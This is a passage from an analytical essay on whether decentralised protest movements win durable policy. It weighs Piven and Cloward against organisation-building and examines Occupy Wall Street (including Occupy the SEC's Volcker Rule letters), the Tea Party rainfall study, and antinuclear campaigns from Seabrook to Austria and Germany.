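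This distinction is separate from the one between leaderless and staff-led groups. A staff-led group that emails a million supporters before each vote is only mobilising, while the SNCC organisers who asked Mississippi residents to work out their own plans were organising in Han's sense. But organising requires somebody to teach people month after month, and a leaderless network that forms within days around one protest will have few people able to do that.

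### The case against building organisations

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied American movements of unemployed and industrial workers in the 1930s, and the later civil rights and welfare rights movements. They argued that poor people have little money or influence to bargain with, so their power lies in refusing to do what institutions rely on them to do, such as work, pay rent or obey the law. In their view, this disruption won the movements what concessions they got.

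Piven and Cloward argue that building a mass organisation wastes this power. Recruiting members and raising funds take up time while people are angry enough to act. An organisation that needs money also turns to wealthy or official backers, who support it only while it helps keep things calm. By the time the protest subsides, the leaders have an office and a membership list, but the authorities no longer have a reason to fear them. Fuller's chapter gives the example of a peace group the author was involved in, whose one staff member spent most of his time raising money that mostly went on his salary.

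If Piven and Cloward are right, Gamson was measuring the wrong thing. A charter and a committee might help a group gain recognition while the disruption around it produces the concessions. The 120 experts in Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) also valued disruption, ranking its strategic, nonviolent use as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success. But their ranking is an opinion about tactics, and well-organised groups can be disruptive too.

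The evidence on whether disruption brings concessions is mixed. Much of it concerns the American urban riots of the 1960s, which Piven and Cloward linked to the growth of welfare. Among the studies Giugni reviews, one comparison of states found some support for a link between riots and growth in the number of people receiving the main cash benefit for poor families. Another found no relation between the violence in a city and black residents' later gains in income or employment. A third found that cities raised spending on policing and punishing rioters more than on helping them. Giugni concludes that this research is inconclusive.

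Piven and Cloward also held that governments usually withdraw such concessions once the turmoil ends, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a durable rule. This is a good reason to demand as much as possible while the turmoil lasts, but somebody must defend the gains later. According to Fuller's chapter, research on other movements suggests that informal groups are better at building solidarity and using disruptive tactics, while formal organisations are better placed to raise outside money and hold on to what a movement has won. If so, a movement might need different structures at different times.

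In *If We Burn* (2023), the journalist Vincent Bevins reads the mass protests of the 2010s as a warning against relying on disruption alone. His central case is Brazil. In June 2013 the Free Fare Movement, a small group that rejected leaders and decided by consensus, called protests in São Paulo against a 20-centavo rise in bus fares. Police violence against the marchers drew far larger crowds, and within two weeks the city cancelled the increase.

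The group had won what it asked for. But many of the newcomers had other causes, some of them hostile to the left-wing organisers, and the organisers had no way to decide what the protests were now about. The Free Fare Movement stopped calling marches. In the following years, better-funded groups on the right held street protests to demand the removal of President Dilma Rousseff, whom Congress impeached in 2016. Bevins argues that protests without an organisation to speak for them leave a gap, and that whoever is already organised will fill it. The original victory was also short-lived, as São Paulo raised its fares again in January 2015.

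Piven and Cloward could accept most of this story, because disruption quickly won the concession. But if the activists had spent the previous years building a larger organisation, Piven and Cloward would expect fewer protests, while Bevins would expect a movement able to use its success. A single case is not enough to show who is right. Egypt, another of Bevins's cases, also shows that organisation does not guarantee lasting success. The highly disciplined Muslim Brotherhood won the elections after Mubarak's fall, but the army removed it from power in 2013.

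### Why structure and success go together

In both Gamson's data and the historical cases, groups choose their structure partly in response to their prospects, a problem that better statistics cannot easily remove. Groups that expect to negotiate with a sympathetic government have a reason to elect spokespeople, while groups whose members the authorities refuse to meet, or are likely to arrest, have reasons to avoid identifiable leaders. The second kind will probably lose more often, whatever structure they pick.

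Success can also create structure, because a group that is winning attracts members and donations, then hires staff and writes a constitution to manage them. Suppose 100 groups campaign, 50 win, and structure has no effect on which ones do. At the start, 10 of the eventual winners and 10 of the eventual losers have a central office. Half of the other 40 winners then open one because they are doing well. A researcher who looks at the groups afterwards will find that 75% of those with an office won, compared with 33% of those without. Researchers can reduce this error by recording each group's structure before it wins anything, but old records often do not show when a group adopted its structure.

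Missing records may bias the results in the other direction. Organisations with charters and membership lists leave archives even when they achieve nothing, while a loose group that failed within months may leave no trace. The same selection effect may make networks like those Gerlach and Hine studied look more successful than they are. *Movement Emergence and Success* points out a similar weakness in case studies. Scholars have relied heavily on single studies of major movements, so they often choose their cases by the outcome they want to explain.

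None of these datasets shows whether a movement won a durable rule. Gamson counted advantages gained during a challenge or its aftermath, but did not check whether they were still in place decades later. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its goal within about a year of its peak, even if a new dictator followed. Standards like these would count the Free Fare Movement as a success for winning eighteen months of cheaper bus fares.

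## What did Occupy Wall Street change in policy?

Gamson's method would be hard to apply to Occupy Wall Street because its participants never agreed on what they wanted the government to do. No legislature passed a law that Occupy had drafted. Its best-documented contribution to federal policy came from a handful of participants with experience in finance, and concerned the details of a banking rule that Congress had ordered a year before the protest began. Occupy had a much larger effect on public debate, though a good part of that effect faded within months.

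### Two months in Zuccotti Park

In July 2011 *Adbusters*, an anti-consumerist magazine, called for a "Tahrir moment" in lower Manhattan. Activists planned the protest at weekly meetings through August, according to *Changing the Subject* (Milkman, Luce and Lewis, 2014), which draws on interviews with 25 core activists, most of them veterans of earlier protests. On 17 September about 2,000 people assembled and occupied Zuccotti Park, a privately owned square open to the public. One of the planners expected the police to break up the occupation after perhaps two days.

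Police drew national attention to the camp when they pepper-sprayed nonviolent protesters on 24 September and arrested more than 700 people on the Brooklyn Bridge on 1 October, according to the Los Angeles Times. By mid-October people had held or planned demonstrations in 951 cities in 82 countries. On 15 November the New York police cleared the park, during a wave of similar evictions in other cities.

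The camp's only official decision-making body was its General Assembly, which met twice a day and was open to anyone. The crowd repeated each speaker's words so people at the back could hear. Facilitators sought consensus, but a 90% vote could override a block. In the second week, some South Asian activists, most of them visiting the park for the first time that evening, blocked a draft declaration that spoke of one united "human race" because they thought the wording erased centuries of racism. The facilitator was impatient with them, but after a couple of hours of argument the assembly passed an amended text. One of the objectors left feeling "very empowered" and kept coming back.

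The assembly worked less well as attendance rose to hundreds and sometimes thousands. Activists complained about the time it took, about people who came to disrupt it, some of whom they suspected of working for the police, and about the influence of confident, educated white men. Lone objectors do not explain these problems, because the 90% rule prevented any one person from blocking a decision. Much of the practical work moved to working groups, which numbered more than 100 at the peak. Some of them decided by majority vote.

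In October the assembly approved a spokescouncil, to which each working group would send a rotating delegate. According to Milkman and colleagues, the council could debate and advise but not make decisions, and some activists still feared that it would add a layer of hierarchy. It first met on 7 November, eight days before the eviction, so nobody can say whether it would have helped.

Donations made the need for a structure urgent. According to HuffPost, about 8,000 donors gave $485,000 in the first month, and the camp spent only $66,000 of it. Some protesters accused the finance group of hoarding, but the group had no authority of its own. Venugopal (2011) reported that the assembly had to approve every expense over $100, which made things difficult for a woman who was spending about $200 a day on the protesters' laundry. The Village Voice's *Occupy Wall Street to Establish $100K Bail Fund*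 quotes an activist who thought most people wanted to get rid of the money because it was "more problem than good".

### The argument over demands

Occupy never issued a formal list of demands, and many of its organisers defended this as a strategy. A demand for student debt relief, for example, would have given someone facing foreclosure less reason to come. Michael Ellick, a minister who took part, told Milkman and colleagues that naming one issue would alienate everyone who had a different one. Stephen Lerner, a labour organiser, thought the protesters had already made the biggest demand by insisting that the whole system was broken. Some also held that direct action meant refusing to recognise existing political structures, and petitioning Congress would have contradicted that.

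A survey that Milkman and colleagues conducted at a march on 1 May 2012 supports the first of these arguments. They asked 729 people which issues had led them to support Occupy. Inequality or "the 1%" was the most common answer, but only 47.5% mentioned it. About a quarter named money in politics, 17% student debt and 12% health care, so no single bill would have covered all the issues they raised.

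The case against vague goals concerns what happens after people join. Jonathan Smucker, an organiser who joined Occupy despite early doubts, came to think that participants who come mainly for a sense of belonging will put their energy into the group's identity unless they also have concrete political goals. Common Dreams' *Occupy Had Its Shortcomings, But It Was Hardly Forgettable* (2015) summarises his criticism as a claim that Occupy became more about occupying than about Wall Street. The two sides may both be right, but about different months. Vagueness helped the camp grow in October, but by December its participants had no agreed next step and no proposal for a sympathetic official to enact.

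### How much of the change in debate lasted

American newspapers published 409 stories containing the word "inequality" in October 2010 and 1,269 in October 2011, when the Occupy camp was in place, according to HuffPost. The phrase "richest one percent" had previously appeared in 11 to 32 stories a month, and in October 2011 it appeared in 174.

The most careful study of this change, *The Rise of Inequality* (Gaby and Caren, 2016), analysed 7,024 articles on inequality from eight newspapers, published before, during and after the protests. Attention to inequality increased, and coverage shifted towards issues such as the middle class and the minimum wage. Think tanks and social movement organisations also had more influence on the coverage than before Occupy. Gaby and Caren call this "discursive eruption", in which a radical movement can set off coverage but cannot control its content once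 other people join in. The result was mixed for Occupy, because a legislature can vote on a minimum wage, but the people best placed to propose one were in established organisations.

Estimates of how long the increase in coverage lasted vary with the source and the outlets counted. In four leading newspapers, "income inequality" appeared 8 to 15 times a month before the protests, 44 times in October 2011 and 64 times in January 2012, but only 16 times in March, according to Common Dreams (2012). If the middle of the earlier range is the baseline, less than a tenth of the January increase remained in March. A different count, in Common Dreams' *Media Attention and the Political Impacts of Occupy Wall Street* (2012), put coverage of inequality that March at still almost double its earlier level.

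*Inequality After Occupy* (Lewis, 2014) tracked the phrase for longer and in a wider range of news. Through the end of 2012, mentions stayed about a third above the level before Occupy. They then rose again, and in December 2013 were more than 50% above the peak during the occupation. Not all of this second rise can be attributed to Occupy, because by then fast-food workers were on strike, New York had elected a mayor who campaigned on inequality, and President Obama was calling for higher wages. The smaller increase that lasted through 2012 is easier to attribute to Occupy, although that year's presidential election also gave reporters reasons to write about the rich.

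### Occupy the SEC

In the autumn of 2011, some of Occupy's supporters formed a working group called Occupy the SEC, after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The group said its members included traders, quantitative analysts and compliance officers with decades of combined experience at large financial firms. They took up the Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 in response to the financial crisis.

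The rule bars banks from "proprietary trading", which means trading for their own profit instead of on behalf of customers, and limits their stakes in hedge funds. The principle is simple but hard to apply, because legal and illegal trades can look the same. A bank may buy a million shares because its customers will want them next week, which the law allows, or because it expects the price to rise, which the law forbids. It may also call a bet a "hedge", meaning a trade that offsets a risk it already has. Congress left five agencies to write the tests to distinguish these trades, and a bank's lawyers could use a loose test to justify forbidden ones.

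American agencies must invite public comment on rules they propose, but banks and their lawyers usually write most of the comments on a rule like this, as BuzzFeed News noted. Occupy the SEC held regular meetings and a "Volcker Rule Book Club" to work through the proposal. By the deadline of 13 February 2012 it had filed a 325-page letter answering 244 of the agencies' 395 questions, according to PortlandWiki's *Occupy the SEC*. The longest of five letters from the main securities industry association ran to 173 pages, according to The Nation's *Occupying the SEC for a Stronger Volcker Rule*. The finance journalist Felix Salmon (2012) named seven main authors and called Occupy the SEC's letter "absolutely astonishing". Others were also impressed by its grasp of detail. In April Occupy the SEC (2012) sent another letter, answering questions that only the commodities regulator had asked.

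The agencies issued the final rule on 10 December 2013. Their published explanation cites the group's letter repeatedly, often in footnotes that also list letters from other supporters of a strict rule, including Senators Jeff Merkley and Carl Levin, who had sponsored the provision. So officials read the letter and dealt with its arguments. Showing that they changed the rule because of it is much harder, since agencies also cite comments they reject, and several commenters often made the same point. In May 2012 JPMorgan Chase also disclosed heavy losses on trades that it had described as hedging, and this may have influenced the final rule's stricter conditions for hedges more than any letter did.

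The rule's basic ban on proprietary trading survived, but Congress and the agencies later loosened other parts. In 2018 Congress exempted most banks with assets of $10 billion or less, and the agencies proposed to relax the rule for the rest. Occupy the SEC (2018) filed another letter, urging the agencies to consider strengthening the rule as well as weakening it. In 2019 the agencies went ahead. They dropped the presumption that a position held for less than 60 days counted as proprietary trading, removed the requirement to analyse whether a hedge was correlated with the risk it was meant to offset, and reduced compliance duties for banks that trade little. In 2020 they let banks invest in more kinds of funds, including some venture capital funds.

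This is the nearest Occupy came to securing a durable rule, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Congress had already passed the statute. Submitting a public comment requires no mandate, so the group, a reading group on bank regulation, could write to the agencies without having to speak for the whole movement or promise to end a protest. It was also the kind of small group with a definite task that Freeman thought could work without a formal structure. It was still defending the rule nearly seven years after the eviction.

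### Debt, wages and elections

Milkman and colleagues give Occupy "at least partial credit" for several other concessions in late 2011 and early 2012. Lewis links Occupy to the wage campaigns and left-wing election victories that followed. Identifiable people and organisations connect Occupy to some of these outcomes, but the evidence for the other links is mainly timing.

| Outcome | Documented link to Occupy | Other causes and limits |
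|---|---|---|
| Rolling Jubilee, launched in November 2012 | Grew out of an Occupy working group; within weeks it had raised about $350,000, enough to buy and cancel about $7 million of debt | Relieved individual debtors without changing the law |
| Higher minimum wages | Occupy activists supported low-wage workers' campaigns; one of them, Kshama Sawant, won a seat on Seattle's council in 2013 | Unions organised and paid for much of the campaign; many wage campaigns predate Occupy |
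| Extension of New York's "millionaires' tax", December 2011 | Governor Andrew Cuomo changed his tax plan soon after the protests | Unions and Democratic legislators were already pressing for it |
| Defeat of the Stop Online Piracy Act, early 2012 | Little beyond timing | Large internet companies and their users campaigned against the bill |

Of the policy campaigns that followed Occupy, the one on debt is the easiest to trace back to it. Rolling Jubilee could buy debts for about five cents on the dollar because lenders had largely given up on collecting them. Some of its organisers later founded the Debt Collective. In 2015 the Collective backed a repayment strike by former students of Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain that had collapsed, and in 2022 the Education Department cancelled the students' remaining federal loans. However, state prosecutors had also pursued Corinthian for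 fraud, and borrowers already had a legal right to seek relief if a college had deceived them.

Minimum-wage laws are the most durable rules on the list, but it is unclear how much Occupy contributed to them. Seattle adopted a $15 minimum in 2014. Sawant was a forceful advocate for it on the council, but the new mayor had campaigned for the same figure and unions had organised for it. Occupy's veterans also helped build support for Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, a considerable change for people who had treated electoral politics as a trap, though Sanders lost the nomination.

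### The Tea Party took another route

The Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, began in early 2009 and was also decentralised. It had hundreds of local groups and several competing national organisations, none of which could command the rest. But its members backed candidates. According to MPR News' *Occupy Wall Street reaches 1-month birthday* (2011), Lisa Deaton, a Tea Party leader in Indiana, thought Occupy and the Tea Party began similarly, with people who "wanted to vent". She thought the critical step was to turn that emotion towards changing the government.

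*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to measure what the Tea Party's first big rallies achieved. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in 542 counties on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Large rallies happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so comparing places by rally size alone would reveal little about the rallies' effect. But rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, and after adjusting for how likely rain was in each place, whether it rained that day was close to random. Any later difference between the wet and dry places could therefore be attributed to the rallies.

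Dry counties had about 13% more local Tea Party organisers the following year, and roughly twice the turnout at the 2010 rallies. The Republican vote share in the 2010 House elections was about 1.6 percentage points higher there. Each additional protester corresponded to about 12 more Republican votes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Members of Congress from dry districts also voted more conservatively, on roughly one more of the 24 votes that the American Conservative Union scored in 2010. Democratic incumbents there were about nine percentage points more likely to retire. The effects on Congress did not fade, so Madestam and colleagues doubt that politicians were merely treating the crowds as information about public opinion. They think the rallies introduced people to one another, and that those people then did the political work.

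The Tea Party study is better causal evidence than anything available for Occupy, but it compares large and small rallies within one kind of movement, so it cannot show that backing candidates works better than refusing to. Rain may have affected votes by reducing press coverage of the rallies as well as their size. The Tea Party also had other advantages, including wealthy national organisations and an opposition party eager for its votes.

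Electoral success did not make the Tea Party's gains permanent either. The House majority elected in 2010 forced through caps on federal spending in 2011, which later Congresses repeatedly raised and then let expire. By 2012 the movement had shrunk to little more than a caucus in Congress, according to a study by Andrew Perrin, Caren and colleagues. But it did have legislators who could vote on its behalf after the rallies stopped.

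### Eviction, procedure or the lack of demands?

The eviction is the obvious explanation for Occupy's decline. Newcomers had joined at the park, and after the eviction they had nowhere to go. People who had travelled to New York for the camp went home or looked for housing. GlobalPost reported that donations in one month after the eviction had reached only about $28,000, compared with $330,000 in the first 17 days of October. The assembly froze spending on new projects.

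The camp was losing media attention before the police cleared it. The protests made up 10% of news coverage in the week of 10 October and only 1% in the week before the eviction, according to the Pew Research Center. In the week of the eviction, the figure rose to 13%, mostly because of stories about confrontations with police and city governments. The eviction brought Occupy its most news coverage in any week, but it also took away the place that made the movement easy to join. Some organisers were relieved to leave. Marisa Holmes, who had facilitated many of the assemblies, described the loss as painful but also as a chance to start again, given the trouble inside the park.

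They made so little of that chance because of their procedures. The assembly was already failing in October, and the eviction dispersed the crowd but left the movement with no better way to decide what to do next. This fits Tufekci's account of tactical freeze, though the New York group had barely tried its new spokescouncil. The lack of demands had a similar effect. A list of demands would not have saved the camp, and with Republicans in control of the House, Congress would probably have ignored it, but it might have given people something to work on together in January.

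The sociologist Craig Calhoun (2013) doubts that there is much failure to explain. He calls Occupy "more moment than movement", a loose coalition of people who already had other causes and went back to them afterwards. What the debt campaigners and Occupy the SEC did later supports this view. On that reading, the police ended the moment, and its results depended on whether participants had somewhere to continue their work. Those who did were mostly in small groups with a specific aim, or in unions and other organisations that predated Occupy.

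## Did campaigns against nuclear power win lasting limits?

Occupy took much of its method from the campaigns against nuclear power of the 1970s. Unlike Occupy, those campaigns had a specific demand that a government could grant. Activists in North America and western Europe tried to stop particular reactors by occupying the building sites, and they usually failed. Several places adopted binding limits on nuclear power, and some have lasted for about half a century. But legislators, voters and political parties made those limits, and California's came before the best-known American occupations.

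### The Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook

In 1976 the US government issued a construction permit for two reactors at Seabrook, on the coast of New Hampshire, despite opposition from local towns. That July a citizens' group from Seabrook and 14 other groups formed the Clamshell Alliance to stop the project, The Harvard Crimson reported. The alliance took its strategy from Wyhl, a West German village where thousands of people had occupied a reactor site the year before.

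Police arrested 18 people at the Clamshell Alliance's first occupation, on 1 August 1976, and 180 at the second, three weeks later. On 30 April 1977 about 2,000 people walked onto the site. They had trained in nonviolence for five to seven hours and joined affinity groups. The organisers had told the police, the National Guard and the electricity company their plans in advance, according to the Alliance's *Seabrook* (2024). One participant remembers meeting for hours in the site's parking lot, in the Alliance's *Clam Magic* (2023).

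Police arrested just over 1,400 people, and the state held them in National Guard armories. Hundreds refused bail and kept making decisions by consensus in custody. Holding them was costing the state tens of thousands of dollars, according to Poster House's *Seabrook Occupation & Restoration*. After two weeks the governor agreed to release them on favourable terms.

Gary Downey, an anthropologist who did fieldwork inside the Clamshell Alliance in 1978 and 1979, counts about three dozen similar groups that formed in the year after the occupation (*Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, 1986). According to *The Theology of Consensus* (2015), Clamshell's combination of consensus, affinity groups and a spokescouncil was the prevailing structure for direct action in the United States by the end of the 1980s.

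### An accepted offer and a split

Each occupation had led to roughly ten times as many arrests as the one before, and members expected this to continue. By May 1978 more than 5,000 people had trained for a fourth occupation, planned for 24 June. The state's attorney general, Thomas Rath, then offered the site for a legal rally if the Alliance called off the occupation and everyone left afterwards.

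The regional delegates on the Alliance's Coordinating Committee took the offer back to their local groups, which turned it down. But press reports of a coming invasion by violent outsiders frightened people near the plant. Cindy Girvani Leerer, a local member of the committee, recalls in the Clamshell Alliance's *The Grapes of Rath* that all but one of the landowners who had offered space for the protesters withdrew. At an emergency meeting, the delegates agreed by consensus to accept the offer, this time without properly consulting their groups. Between 18,000 and 20,000 people came to the rally, and they left as agreed.

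Unlike the occupiers of Gezi Park, Clamshell accepted an offer and kept the deal, so a leaderless movement can sometimes make one. But its delegates had no authority to accept the offer, and many members felt betrayed. Some formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy.

Leerer still thinks the decision was necessary. In its founding statement, the Alliance promised both to occupy the site and to let local people decide their communities' future, and by June 1978 it could not do both. Leerer also believes the Alliance would have broken up anyway. Members already disagreed about whether to cut the fences around the site. Some thought this harmed nobody and was the only way to stop construction. Others considered property damage a form of violence, or feared it would lose them public support.

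A congress in January 1979 considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March more than 150 members spent a weekend in Worcester, Massachusetts, discussing how to make decisions. They agreed that a 90% vote could settle a question when the meeting was hopelessly deadlocked. Five people had formal objections but let the proposal pass. In June the new rule failed to settle the argument over cutting fences, because neither side had 90% of the vote. Supporters of fence-cutting left to organise as the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook, which made decisions by a 75% majority.

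The Coalition could make decisions more easily, but it had no more success at the fence. In October 1979, 400 police officers used water cannon, tear gas and clubs to keep out about 3,000 people. The Harvard Crimson's *A Weekend at Seabrook* (1979) describes officers spraying Mace into protesters' eyes from inches away. In January 1980, the factions met to make peace and agreed to support any protest that did not involve "violence against people", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Clamshell Coalition Agrees on Tactics*. That May, 900 officers easily repelled 1,800 people, and participation kept falling. Early in 1981, the Alliance chose a location for its next congress when nobody from that region was present, and the congress never took place. The Coalition had stopped meeting by early 1982.

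These activists valued consensus as a goal as well as a way of making decisions. Downey argues that they saw nuclear power as a means for a powerful few to dominate everyone else, so they could not accept a powerful few in their own organisation. One former member said that the success of the process "was sort of a goal". The historian Barbara Epstein, who went to jail with a related group in California, makes a similar point about the wider movement in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution*. According to the publisher's summary, activists wanted to base all of society on equality and nonviolence. By that measure, the spread of Clamshell's methods was an achievement, even if no binding rule came with it.

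### One reactor and a bankrupt utility

The plant's main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, cancelled one of the two reactors. The other began operating in 1990 and still runs. The company went bankrupt in 1988, and another utility took it over.

A dispute over electricity bills did much to cause the bankruptcy. The company wanted to charge customers for the reactors during construction. In 1978 Hugh Gallen won the governorship largely by opposing these charges, according to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, a history by a former member of the Alliance's staff. The next year the state banned them, and the company had to keep borrowing to pay for a plant that earned nothing. Clamshell members took part in the campaign against the charges, but so did many people who cared more about their bills than about radiation. The campaign hurt the company more than any occupation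 did, and it required winning an election and passing a law.

### Diablo Canyon

The Abalone Alliance formed in California in 1977 and copied Clamshell's structure. It wanted to stop Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant that Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) was completing near San Luis Obispo. In September 1981 police made more than 1,900 arrests during a ten-day blockade.

That same month an engineer at PG&E discovered that the company had used the wrong drawings to design some of the plant's earthquake supports. Federal regulators suspended the plant's licence in November. The engineer's discovery caused the suspension, though the blockade had made the mistake more embarrassing by drawing national attention to Diablo Canyon. PG&E made repairs, and the reactors began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986. The Alliance dissolved in 1985.

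Opponents seemed to have won in 2016, when PG&E negotiated a deal with trade unions and staff-led environmental groups to close the Diablo Canyon reactors as their licences expired in 2024 and 2025. But in 2022 California's government feared electricity shortages, and the legislature passed a law allowing the reactors to run until 2029 and 2030. The closure plan was a utility's commitment that state regulators had approved, which made it easier to undo than a general ban.

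### Limits that legislators and voters made

California's general ban is much older. By early 1976, opponents of nuclear power had gathered enough signatures to put Proposition 15 on the June ballot. The measure would have restricted new and existing reactors unless the industry accepted full liability for accidents and the legislature approved the plants' safety systems. Environmental groups and scientists campaigned for it, and three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division to join them.

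Days before the vote on Proposition 15, the legislature passed a set of milder bills. One bars the state from approving a new nuclear plant until the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste. Voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. The campaign lost the vote but prompted the legislature to restrict new plants, an outcome Gamson might have called preemption. The campaign ended before either Clamshell or Abalone existed.

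The state enforced the law in 1978 by refusing to exempt Sundesert, a plant planned in the desert near the Arizona border. PG&E argued in court that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. It accepted that radiation safety was a federal matter, but let the law stand because it found that the legislature had acted for an economic reason, the risk that a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive. The federal government still has no permanent repository for this waste, so the condition for lifting the moratorium remains unmet.

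Austria's limit came from a referendum. By 1978 the country had finished building its first nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf on the Danube. A loose coalition of local groups, students and conservationists opposed it. The Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, called a national vote that he expected to win, but 50.5% voted against opening the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no, so the result does not measure opposition to nuclear power alone.

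In December 1978 Austria's parliament unanimously passed a law that forbids nuclear power stations unless another referendum approves them. Supporters of the Zwentendorf plant kept trying to reopen the question until 1985, when they failed to win the majority they needed in parliament. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 made another attempt hopeless. In 1999 parliament put the ban into a constitutional law.

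Germany took longer to reach lasting limits. In February 1975, 28,000 people forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, where winegrowers and farmers had joined students from nearby Freiburg. They held it for months. A court halted construction. An appeals court upheld the licence in 1982, but the state's premier soon said that the region did not need the electricity, and the plant was never built.

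Protest elsewhere in West Germany influenced party politics. Opponents of nuclear power helped found the Greens in 1980, and the Social Democrats turned against it during the decade. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, the sociologists Koopmans and Duyvendak compare how countries reacted to the Chernobyl accident. In the weeks after it, nobody could reliably tell which parts of western Europe the fallout would affect most. Yet protest rose sharply in West Germany, only slightly in France and not at all in the Netherlands. At one bridge over the Rhine, German officials forbade children to play on the grass, while French officials said that lettuces very similar to those on the German side were harmless. The German movement was already campaigning against a reprocessing plant in Bavaria, and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration there less than a month before the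 accident. A few months after the accident, the Social Democrats resolved to phase out nuclear power within ten years.

Germany's Social Democrats did not form a national government with the Greens until 1998. The coalition negotiated a timetable with the utilities for closing the reactors and passed it into law in 2002, along with a ban on new plants. In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Merkel shut the oldest reactors within days, very large crowds demonstrated, and the Greens won control of the state that includes Wyhl. By July parliament had voted overwhelmingly to close every reactor by the end of 2022. An energy crisis delayed the last three closures until April 2023.

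| Limit | Who protested | Who made the rule | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California moratorium, 1976 | Environmental groups and scientists behind a ballot measure | State legislators, as a milder alternative | Still law |
| Austrian ban, 1978 | A loose coalition of local groups, students and conservationists | Parliament, after a referendum called by the government | Still law, with constitutional force since 1999 |
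| German phase-out, 2002 and 2011 | Local residents, then a national movement linked to the Greens | A Social Democratic and Green coalition, then Merkel's government | Complete; the ban on new plants is still law |
| Diablo Canyon closure plan, 2016 | The Abalone Alliance decades earlier, then environmental groups | PG&E, unions and staff-led environmental groups | Overridden by the legislature in 2022 |

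Decentralised protest contributed more to some of the three surviving rules than to others. The case for its influence is strongest in Germany, where site occupations helped create a national movement and then a party. Even there, the Greens needed elected leaders who could bargain with the utilities. Opponents weakened the first timetable after only one change of chancellor.

### Protest, public opinion and political allies

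Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain such differences by comparing political institutions in four democracies. *Political Process Approach* (Honda, 1997) describes his scheme, in which a country is "open" if outsiders can easily get their demands into the political system, for example through several parties or an independent legislature. It is "strong" if its government can carry out what it decides. Kitschelt expected movements to cooperate with open systems and confront closed ones, and to win substantial policy changes only where a system was both open and strong.

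| Country | Access for outsiders | Capacity to carry out policy | Policy gains Kitschelt expected | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Large | Decided in 1980 to close all reactors by 2010, then abandoned the plan |
| United States | Open | Weak | Small | New orders dried up, but more than 90 reactors still run |
| France | Closed | Strong | Small | Built more than 50 reactors, which supply most of its electricity |
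| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Small | Closed its last reactor in 2023 |

Kitschelt's scheme fits the 1970s and early 1980s fairly well but poorly predicts which limits would last. Sweden, where Kitschelt expected the largest gains, abandoned its nuclear phase-out, while Germany completed one. Kitschelt did expect closed political systems to push movements towards changing the system itself, including by founding green parties, and this is roughly what happened in Germany. Honda reports the more basic criticism that fixed institutions cannot explain why a movement's strength and tactics change from year to year.

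In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Felix Kolb widens the comparison to 18 countries. Kolb criticises earlier research for leaving out public opinion and conflict among political elites, and finds that both affected how far countries cut their nuclear programmes. The feasibility of a movement's goal also mattered. Kolb had expected movements to do better where a government only had plans for reactors, as in Denmark, Ireland and Norway, than where utilities had already invested heavily in them.

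In *Useless Protest*, Giugni (2007) followed one country, the United States, over time. He counted protests reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the New York Times from 1975 to 1995, then tested whether more antinuclear protest in one year led to fewer reactor construction permits, or slower growth in nuclear power's share of electricity, in the next. He found no significant effect on either. Protest also did not appear to work indirectly, by first changing public opinion or politicians' statements. Lobbying money and the size of antinuclear organisations made no measurable difference to policy.

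Giugni did find a weak effect when protest and public opposition were high at the same time. This combination was associated with slower growth in nuclear output, but not with fewer permits. He concludes that movements need favourable public opinion or powerful allies when they mobilise.

This is weak evidence. The result rests on 16 yearly observations with no control variables, and it passes only a lenient statistical test that unrelated variables would pass one time in ten. Giugni ran ten tests of combined effects on nuclear policy, so about one would likely pass by chance. Three passed, but they used much of the same data. Reactors also take many years to build, so protest is unlikely to reduce output a year later by stopping construction. The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is a simpler explanation. Protest peaked that year, and nuclear output fell in 1979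 and 1980 as regulators kept several reactors shut for safety work.

The same weaknesses mean that Giugni's study cannot show that protest is useless. Its tests could easily miss a modest effect. They also look for change, whereas a movement may succeed by preventing a government from expanding nuclear power. Few studies have considered this possibility, according to *A Boolean Analysis of Movement Impact on Nuclear Energy Policy* (2010). Giugni accepts that activists could reasonably count an unchanged policy as a success.

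### Did costs stop the reactors?

American leaders once expected the country to have as many as 1,000 reactors by the end of the twentieth century. In the Boston Globe's *Legacy of Seabrook nuclear protest debated* (2017), Tom Wellock, a historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the antinuclear movement, and the Seabrook protests in particular, considerable credit for preventing that expansion. The main rival explanation is that reactors became a bad investment.

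The timing favours the rival explanation. US utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the year before the Clamshell Alliance formed. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The Three Mile Island accident came too late to explain the fall in orders, though it led to stricter rules and further cancellations.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains a large part of why utilities cancelled nuclear plants. Demand had grown by about 7% a year before the oil crisis of 1973, and by roughly 3% a year afterwards. Over ten years, demand nearly doubles at 7% but rises by only about a third at 3%, so a utility that had planned for the faster rate would need about a third of the extra capacity it expected. Interest rates and construction costs were also rising. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well, which protests against nuclear power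 cannot explain.

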